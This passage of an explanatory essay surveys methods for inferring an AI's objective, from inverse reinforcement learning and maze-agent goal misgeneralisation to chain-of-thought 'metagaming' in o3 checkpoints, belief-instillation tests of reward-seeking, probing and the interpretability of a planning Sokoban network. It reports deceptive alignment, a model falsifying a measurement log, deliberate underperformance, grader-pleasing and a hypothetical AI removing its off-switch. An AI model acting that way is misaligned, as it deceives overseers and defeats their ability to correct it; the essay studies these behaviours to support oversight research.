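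Agents that act partly at random can reveal more about their objectives than optimal ones, because how often they take each action shows how strongly they prefer it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that if an agent trades off reward against randomness in a known way, observing it in two suitably different environments, or under two discount factors, is typically enough to identify its reward.

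All these methods assume that a model's behaviour reflects its objective, which would not hold for a deceptively aligned model. If such a model recognises that an environment is a test, it may choose what the tester hopes to see. The extra environments would then narrow down the reward it is imitating rather than its own objective.

### What remains unpredictable when the goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its actions in a new environment, because they also depend on what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much this uncertainty limits prediction. They assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment. The observer can then rule out an action in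 a new environment if every set of beliefs consistent with the recorded behaviour makes some other action better.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of these, and treatment 0 for only one. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The log has no data on how the other three kinds respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. The AI may believe that treatment 1 works for two of them and treatment 0 for none, which gives overall success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Or it may believe that treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 for none, which gives 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so the observer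 cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

In this example, treatment 1's advantage among the patients the log covers is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other patients make up 0.6 of the total and could shift the comparison by that much in either direction, so treatment 1's overall advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if its known disadvantage were larger than the share of patients the log does not cover.

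Bellot and colleagues also prove that if nothing is specified about how the environment changes, the log does not rule out any action. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds.

The case closest to objective detection is one where the agent has learned a proxy for the measured utility. If nothing is known about how the two are related, behaviour again rules out nothing. If the proxy is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the real outcome is good, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the agent pursued the real outcome. This bound is still informative, but the 90% figure is an assumption about the internal objective, which is what the overseer set out to discover.

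### Cheese or corner

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that trained agents learn such proxies. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin. The maze-solving mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese comes from the same line of work. These experiments helped establish the term "goal misgeneralisation".

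*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. It calls a maze *distinguishing* if the best way to pursue the proxy in it is a poor way to pursue the intended goal. Suppose that a fraction α of training mazes are distinguishing and that the total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training may stop at any agent within ε of the best average, it may stop at this one. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely that is.

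In a hypothetical log, a mouse has run 1,000 mazes, and the cheese was in the top-right corner in 990 of them. "Seek the cheese" and "seek the corner" predict the same behaviour in those 990 mazes, so only the other ten can help an observer distinguish the two hypotheses. In those ten, the mouse went to the cheese eight times and to the corner twice.

Suppose that a cheese-seeker reaches the cheese in 90% of such mazes and ends up in the corner in the other 10%, and that a corner-seeker does the reverse. Each run to the cheese multiplies the odds in favour of cheese-seeking by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each run to the corner divides them by 9. The result is

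9^8 / 9^2 = 9^6 = 531,441.

An overseer who initially thought corner-seeking was a thousand times more likely than cheese-seeking would now favour cheese-seeking by about 531 to 1. All of this evidence comes from ten mazes. A million more mazes with the cheese in the corner would add none, because both objectives predict the same behaviour there.

This number depends on several assumptions. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of only 1.5^6, or about 11. The calculation also treats the ten mazes as independent. If the cheese was close to the mouse in all of them, the runs would support "go to the nearest object" just as well. And the calculation compares only two hypotheses. The ten runs are about 1.6 times as likely if the mouse values both targets and picks the cheese 80% of the time when they are apart as they are if it seeks only the cheese.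 The same ratio holds for a corner-seeker that goes to the cheese 80% of the time in unusual mazes because it suspects a test.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

Mixed goals of this kind are common in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Of 108 agents, 12 learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. The study then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 runs per pair.

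Training had not required the agents to choose sensibly between unfamiliar objects, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and predicted that the agent would favour the object with the higher score. These predictions were right about 90% of the time on held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent that had learned to seek red crosses might therefore also seek other crosses, although a reader of its training log could not tell whether it was following the colour, the shape or both.

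Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the new goal had nothing in common with the old one. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new goal's other feature less. A log that covers only the last stage can therefore lack evidence of preferences that the agent still has.

Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their method gives each agent ten hidden numbers that determine how much it values each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. Training on one object raises the value of other objects in proportion to how similar they are to the network, and the method estimates those similarities from agents whose preferences are known. Fitted to agents with one training stage, the method could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version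 that used only the last stage did worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full one, which suggests that order matters less than which goals the agent was trained on.

Brown and Young trained each of these agents only once, all with the same kind of network and the same training algorithm. The experiment still shows how an overseer might use a training history to decide which proxies to suspect, and so which pairs of objects to show the agent.

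### What a log of learning adds

The developer has a record of the agent's behaviour both while it was learning and after it had finished. In 2019 Alexis Jacq and colleagues proposed inferring a reward from this kind of record by looking for one that would explain the agent's improvements.

A simple version assumes that at each update the agent works out Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its old policy. It then adopts a new policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ sets how random its choices are. For any two actions a and b, the observer can reverse this calculation:

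Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ ln(π_new(a|s) / π_new(b|s)).

If τ is 1 and the updated agent turns left at a junction 88% of the time and right 12% of the time, turning left was worth about 2 units more than turning right. The observer knows the old policy and can use it to infer a reward from these differences, although potential shaping still leaves some ambiguity. Later methods make other assumptions about the learner, for example that it adjusts its policy in small steps toward higher expected reward.

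An agent that is still learning reveals more about its objective than a finished agent does, because it makes mistakes. It visits squares that it will later avoid, and how quickly it stops visiting them shows how bad they are. The corridor mouse that secretly valued the left-hand square might have lingered there early on.

However, this method is seriously limited as a way to detect a model's objective, because the reward that drives improvement during training is the training objective, which the developer already knows. In the 990 mazes with the cheese in the corner, the same reward for reaching the cheese would drive the updates of both a future corner-seeker and a future cheese-seeker. Inference from learning would be more useful if a model kept learning by itself after training, using its own standard of success.

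The same reasoning applies to attempts to recover a reward model from a trained language model. Developers often fine-tune language models to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. If this training reaches its optimum, the rewards of two answers y and z to the same prompt must satisfy

r(y) − r(z) = β [ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π_new(z)/π_old(z))].

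If training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 30% and lowers that of another from 40% to 20%, the reward for the first must be higher than the reward for the second by β ln 6, or about 1.8β. An overseer can compute this difference for any pair of answers from two checkpoints and see what training has favoured, which may not be what the developer intended.

But the formula produces a reward for *any* two models that can give the same answers, even if they differ only by random noise. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for "whatever the mouse actually does", this reward always fits the behaviour. It is evidence about an objective only if a much simpler reward, fitted to some prompts, also predicts how the model's answers change on other prompts.

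### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning could settle questions that a model's actions leave open. If a mouse wrote "the cheese has moved, but I'll head for the corner", a single maze would be enough to show that it was aiming for the corner rather than the cheese. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model would have written the same thing if it had acted for some other reason.

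*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines written reasoning in checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, for signs of *metagaming*. The post defines this as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model metagames when it reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code after submission.

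Metagaming increased during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where reasoning length hardly changed. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar trend. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related experiment in which the model also came to follow hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

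The text was harder to use as evidence of motive than these figures suggest. As training went on, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly to mean oversight outside the task. The researchers found these terms only by reading large amounts of text. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that they could not read the model's reasons for misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought.

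A transcript that OpenAI published with the work shows the difficulty, because it supports several accounts of what the model believed. The model had to say whether an exam question about a virus was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It repeatedly changed its mind, guessing which dataset the question came from and which answer the dataset would mark as correct, and still gave the wrong answer.

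Later training made interpretation harder still. One test puts the model under pressure to falsify a log of measurements. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, which had also gone through alignment training, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down. Both explanations predict good behaviour and little written metagaming, so these results do little to distinguish them. On a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming instead rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and was still visible in the model's reasoning, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

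### Testing a motive by changing a belief

Researchers can change what a model believes and watch what it does, rather than rely on the model's own account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to test whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the style. If the first copy used it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the *grader gap* would be 50 percentage points, which would mean that the model tends to side with the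 grader. The opposing authority matters because a model might use a style more often just from having read a lot about it.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints of an o3 training run. The gaps stayed small when the conflicting authorities did not include a grader. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task by any means.

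To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. On one coding style, the grader gap was 86 points for a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks, and 33 points for the unmodified model. Højmark's team also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

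This is stronger evidence of motive than a passive log, because the researchers changed one belief and observed the effect. It also requires more access, since someone has to fine-tune copies of each checkpoint. The method can test only motives the researchers have thought of and written documents about. A large grader gap also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it to keep some other goal from being trained away. The second is deceptive alignment, and the model could behave the same way on these tasks in both cases.

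## What the overseer gains from knowing the model's inputs

An agent in a varied world needs current facts about its target. A mouse that seeks cheese must recognise cheese and also find out where it is in the current maze. Colognese and Jose call these current facts *runtime information*. In *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, Colognese assumes that the overseer has all the agent's past and current observations. The overseer can therefore look inside the agent for quantities that change whenever a particular fact in the inputs changes.

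*High-level interpretability* applies this idea to the AI that sets out to remove its off-switch. Unless its developers have made the task very easy, the AI must track where the switch is and how people guard it. Colognese and Jose expect runtime information to be easier to detect than fixed knowledge, such as what cheese looks like.

They tried the approach on the maze-solving networks. They let a network take one step in a maze, saved its input image and activations, reset the maze and repeated this 1,500 times. They then labelled each image with the positions of the cheese, the mouse and a red gem, and trained probes to predict those positions from the activations.

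### Mutual information and Belrose's correction

Colognese and Jose first described these probes as a way to measure *mutual information*, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity X reduces uncertainty about another quantity Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the *entropy* of Y, the uncertainty about Y measured in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of four corners, its position has an entropy of 2 bits. An activation that reveals only whether the cheese is on the left or the right leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the position.

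The interpretability researcher Nora Belrose objected that probes cannot be measuring this, because of a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A network computes its activations from its input, so no activation can carry more information about the cheese than the image does. The image also shows the gem, whether or not the network uses it. A layer that copied the image would have the highest possible mutual information with the position of every visible object. Colognese and Jose added this correction to their post, along with Belrose's suggestion that probes measure a kind of "usable" information.

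### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor f gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set can achieve:

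H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V.

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

For example, suppose a mouse and a cheese are each equally likely to be in the left or right half of a maze, independently of each other. The task is to predict whether they are in the same half. The input is two numbers, one for the mouse and one for the cheese, with 0 for left and 1 for right. V contains the predictors that take a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability.

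The two numbers together determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them helps predict it. Knowing that the mouse is on the left doesn't help predict whether the cheese is there too, and a weight that improves the prediction in some cases makes it equally worse in others. These predictors do best by answering 50% every time, so the usable information is 0.

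Now suppose a later layer computes an activation that is 1 when the halves match and 0 when they differ, but gets this wrong in 10% of mazes of either kind. A predictor that sees the activation can give the right answer a probability of 90%, and its average surprise is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The usable information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The layer reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.53 but raises the usable information from 0 to 0.53. So a probe can do better on a middle layer than on the raw image without contradicting the theorem.

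An overseer may also want to know how much an activation adds to what a simple predictor could already get from the image. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the usable information that an activation adds to another variable. In the example, the matching activation adds 0.53 bits to the raw input, and an activation that copied the mouse's position would add nothing.

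A low reading is hard to interpret because it depends on the choice of V. Xu and colleagues examined networks trained to remove sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from their representations of people. The training hid the attribute from the kind of predictor used as the adversary, but other kinds could often still recover it. Similarly, an overseer who finds no usable information about an off-switch has shown only that the predictors they tried could not recover it.

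### Changing one feature at a time

When two facts usually occur together in the recorded inputs, it is also hard to tell which one an activation tracks. If the cheese in the training mazes is usually near the top-right corner, an activation that tracks the route to the corner will predict the cheese's position quite well. An overseer who can create inputs can test whether the activation tracks the cheese or the corner by moving the cheese and keeping everything else the same.

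Suppose two mazes have the same walls, and the mouse stands at the same junction in both, where one corridor goes up and another goes right. The top-right corner lies beyond the upper corridor. An overseer might record the following, with invented numbers:

| | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | End of the upper corridor | End of the right-hand corridor |
| Activation p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Activation q | 0.4 | 0.4 |
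| Most likely action | Up | Right |

Activation p depends on the cheese's position or on something that moved with it. Activation q does not respond to this move, however well it predicted the cheese's position in the recorded inputs. The mouse's choice also followed the cheese. If the mouse had gone up in both mazes while p still changed, the overseer would know that the move registered in the network but did not affect the mouse's choice, as one would expect of a corner-seeker.

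The actions can show whether a mouse is seeking cheese or avoiding it, which p alone cannot. The mouse needs to know where the cheese is in either case, and Colognese and Jose acknowledge that their method cannot tell "achieve X" from "achieve the opposite of X".

One pair of mazes still fits several explanations, because moving the cheese also changes its distance and direction from the mouse. The overseer could use a third maze with the cheese in a new place at the same distance, and a fourth with a yellow star instead of the cheese to test whether the network responds to the colour.

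In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used this kind of comparison on a real network. The network was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. When they moved the cheese around a fixed maze, the high activations in channel 55 moved with it. By inspecting images of the activations, they found eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

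They then used matched inputs to test whether the network relied on these channels. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. They did this across 200 mazes and checked the most likely action at a junction where the mouse chooses between cheese and corner. The swap changed that action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's choice mainly through the cheese's position. They also carry other information that matters, because the swap sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse more reliably than editing the channels did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

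Knowing the inputs also helped explain when this mouse misgeneralised. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it went to the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A forecast based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps between them. The mouse seems to respond to cheese that looks close, even if the path to it is long.

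These tests can fail on a deceptive model, as purely behavioural tests do. In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, Colognese accepts that a probe trained on a deceptively aligned agent would detect the agent's temporary target rather than its real one.

### Facts without labels and targets that never vary

The overseer can look for a quantity that tracks the cheese only if they already have the concept of cheese and can say where it is in each input. Colognese and Jose chose cheese, mouse and gem because they knew in advance what the network might be pursuing. They describe *ontology identification*, the problem of matching a model's concepts to those that people use, as a serious obstacle to using the method on advanced systems, whose concepts may have no human equivalent.

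Sometimes people know the concept but cannot tell whether it applies. In Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault example, people cannot label the footage when the tampering is too subtle to see, so there are no labels to correlate with the activations.

Testing every possible label would turn up coincidental correlations. With 1,000 candidate labels and the 32,768 activations in the layer that Mini and colleagues examined, there are almost 33 million pairs to check. Even if all the pairs were unrelated, at least one would probably show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance across 1,500 recorded inputs. The overseer could rule out such coincidences with fresh inputs, but would still need to have thought of the right label.

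A target that never varies causes a different problem. If the mouse always heads for the same square, the target has zero entropy, so nothing in the network can have mutual information with it. The same is true of the thermostat, because no change of input alters its target.

Colognese and Jose ran into a version of this problem when they looked for a representation of the top-right corner. Their mazes varied in size, so the corner's position could vary somewhat, but all the models they tried represented it. Finding that representation therefore did not distinguish a model seeking the corner from one seeking the cheese. Removing the cheese and watching where the mouse goes would be more informative, but the overseer would then be judging by behaviour again.

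### Inputs the overseer has not seen

A quantity may also track the cheese in every recorded input and stop doing so in the next one. If a model behaves differently on one input in a million, the chance that 100 random inputs include such an input is about 0.01%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that posed the ELK problem, bases its research on not trusting such samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the central rule of this approach, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to parts of a model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general.

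The post illustrates the rule with arithmetic. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If a random sample of 1,000 numbers contains 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. The alternative presumes that the values average zero and are unrelated to each other. The estimate for the unchecked numbers therefore stays at zero whatever the sample contains, and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

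This estimate could be badly wrong if the starting assumptions are false. ARC is betting that such a failure always has a structural reason, which someone could find and build into the estimate. For a neural network, that would mean working out from the weights how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example.

In the post, the researcher makes an exception for inputs and accepts samples as evidence about them. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help, so someone has to count. Samples are acceptable here because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. A log of inputs is therefore better evidence of what a model will encounter than of what it will do.

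ARC's alternative is far from ready for use. ARC has a method that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a simple type of network with random weights and random inputs. But according to the post, ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using a model's structure to get a better estimate.

### Tracing a tendency to training text

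A language model's inputs include the text it learned from, all of which its developer can search. *Training-data attribution* tries to identify the training examples responsible for a tendency. The direct way is to retrain the model without an example and see what changes, but doing this for every example would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result instead. If φ measures the behaviour of interest and L(z) is the model's loss on training example z, the influence of z is

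−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇φ and ∇L(z) are the rates at which the behaviour and the loss on example z change as each weight changes, and H is the curvature of the loss over all the training data. For a model with one weight, where ∇φ = 2, ∇L(z) = −3 and H = 4, the influence would be −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5. This is positive, so counting the example slightly more in training would strengthen the behaviour.

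Researchers usually define φ by the model's answer to one prompt, which tends to pick out training text with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead defined it by how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". One test answer gave advice on violent revenge and mentioned privacy and identity checks in passing. The standard method linked it to training examples about topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to examples about criminality and conspiracy theories.

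Checking the rankings by retraining makes the results more convincing than a plausible list of examples would be. Fine-tuning a model on the full OpenAssistant dataset of real conversations raised its "evil" score, as judged by another language model, from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

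However, the ranking behind this best result measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction before fine-tuning. It did not use influence functions or estimate what the model would learn from each example. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. It sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples did not resemble the trait, as with faulty maths solutions that made a model misaligned more generally. The gradient-based methods worked better in such cases.

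Even a correct ranking of training examples by influence does not show what the model learned from them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to find data that raised or lowered misalignment, but could not identify what made that data influential. The most influential examples also differed between models. In the maze case, a perfect attribution method might pick out the mazes with cheese in the corner whether the mouse had learned to seek the cheese or the corner.

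*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim.

Attribution has proved harder still in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it wrote itself. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a short warm-up to teach a small language model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then rewarded it for giving that response. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the response 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers therefore did cause the behaviour, so there was a real cause for attribution methods to find.

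The methods' precision in finding it was 4.1 to 4.9 times better than chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, ignoring the behaviour, did about as well, at 4.2 to 4.5 times. The methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model at all, and could not reliably pick out the responsible answers within those steps. Nautiyal tested only one small model but trained it three times. Attempts to rank individual answers gave different results in each run, whereas the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone aligned with the planted behaviour in all three, as long as Nautiyal measured that behaviour in the model's real answers.

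## What the overseer gains from knowing the architecture

Developers choose an architecture before training starts, and training doesn't change it. The architecture determines the order in which the network computes things, which parts can affect which others, and where the network can keep information from one moment to the next. An overseer who knows these facts can rule out some explanations of the network's behaviour, even ones that fit the behaviour well. For example, a network that has no memory and receives one image at a time cannot be following a plan it made three moves ago, unless the image records that plan.

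The architecture can also limit how far information travels. Many networks that process images or grids use *convolutions*, which compute each square's new activation from a small patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. If the patch is three squares by three, information travels at most one square per layer. After five such layers, a square's activation cannot depend on anything more than five squares away.

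The architecture does not determine which algorithm a network learns. The networks controlling a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner can have the same layers and connections and differ only in their weights. Two networks with the same behaviour can also have different weights, as the rescaled thermostats do. How much the architecture helps an overseer find the objective therefore depends on how much of the algorithm the designers built into it.

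### How much different designs give away

An overseer learns the most from the architecture when the AI is a planner with a separate module for evaluating outcomes. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* places such an agent's target information in its evaluation function. The game-playing system MuZero comes close to this design, because it searches an explicit world model for the actions with the best predicted consequences. With such a design, the overseer knows which module to examine and can feed it invented outcomes to see how it scores them. But the module is usually a trained network too, so its label describes what the designers wanted it to compute, which may differ from what it does compute. Most current systems have no such module. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* wished for a way to build AI that keeps capabilities and objectives separate, since deep learning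 probably mixes the objective into all the weights.

An *actor-critic* network has an output that looks like an evaluation function but does a different job. The actor gives a probability for each action. The critic gives one number, V(s), which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect from situation s onwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, a simple version of the training computes

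δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If δ is positive, the move went better than the critic predicted, so training raises V(s) and makes the move more likely. If δ is negative, training lowers V(s) and makes the move less likely. Suppose γ is 0.8 and a mouse is two moves from the cheese, where V(s) = 0.5. It steps to a square next to the cheese, where V(s′) = 1. The step earns no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3, and training raises V(s) and the probability of that step.

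The reward in this formula is the training reward, and the critic affects the actor only during training. In the usual design, the actor and critic are separate outputs computed from the same layers, and neither feeds into the other, so deleting the critic after training would not change any action.

An accurate critic can hide the agent's objective, because V(s) estimates the reward the agent will get given how it actually behaves. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese but seeks the corner of the maze, and its route there never passes the cheese. The correct value is zero along the whole route, so an overseer who took V for the mouse's objective would wrongly conclude that it wasn't seeking the corner. A critic trained only on mazes with cheese in the corner would probably get these values wrong, but nothing ensures that its errors match the actor's goal.

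A *recurrent* network passes a set of activations, its hidden state, from one step to the next. An overseer who knows that a network is recurrent therefore knows that any stored plan must be in the hidden state, but not what form the plan takes.

The transformer, the design behind most large language models, reveals less. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers kept for each word or part of a word, and can draw on the lists for earlier words. No part of this design is set aside for plans or values. The design does limit how the model can reason, because a late layer's results can reach an earlier layer only through text the model writes and then reads back. Reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text, although the text need not state it openly.

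### A recurrent network that learned to plan

Researchers have had the most success with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in 2019. It runs through its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each layer has 32 channels the size of the board. It has no built-in world model or search procedure. During training, the network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

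The network still behaved as if it planned, solving 4.7% more levels when researchers showed it the opening position ten times before it had to move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in the network's activations. They guessed that it would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For each fact they trained a linear probe with only 160 weights to classify the 32 activations at one square as one of four directions or "never". These probes did far better than probes trained directly on the board, and adding the neighbouring squares' activations helped little. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of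 computation.

To test whether the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a movement direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, and the share when they added random directions of similar size instead.

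| Layer altered | Long walk, probe's directions | Long walk, random directions | Long push, probe's directions | Long push, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For walking, the random directions varied widely in how often they redirected the agent, and some did so quite often. The probes' directions were much more reliable.

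In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of another network of the same design without using probes. They went through all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as *path channels*. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box on that square to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square but happen at different times. Of the other 37 channels, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

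Erasing the state that the path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The cut was 10.5% when the other 37 channels were erased in the same way, and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action than it was about to take. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. They attribute the lower rates to the probes' reliance on channels that only correlate with the plan.

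Because the plan sits in single channels, researchers could also see how the network builds it by reading the *kernels*, the small grids of weights that convolutions apply at every square. For example, if a box is on square 2 of a row and the target is on square 5, the agent must push right from squares 2, 3 and 4. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and activates "box right" at squares 2 and 4. *Plan extension kernels* then copy activation forward from square 2 and backward from square 4, so the two ends meet at square 3. A negative contribution at the target stops the path from extending to square 5.

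The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. Walls produce negative activations, which the kernels pass back along the path until it fades and another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative activations positive when a path had just lost more than half its strength. This preserved the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses.

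If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each direction's activation falls by half of the other's at every update. Starting from 0.6 for "down" and 0.5 for "right", they fall to 0.35 and 0.2, then to 0.25 and 0.025, so a small initial lead soon determines which direction stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

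This explanation also made it possible to repair a failure. The network could not solve a certain zig-zag level on boards larger than 15 by 15, because activation faded along long paths. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels. The explanation still does not cover when the network switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the route.

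### Whether the plan reveals the goal

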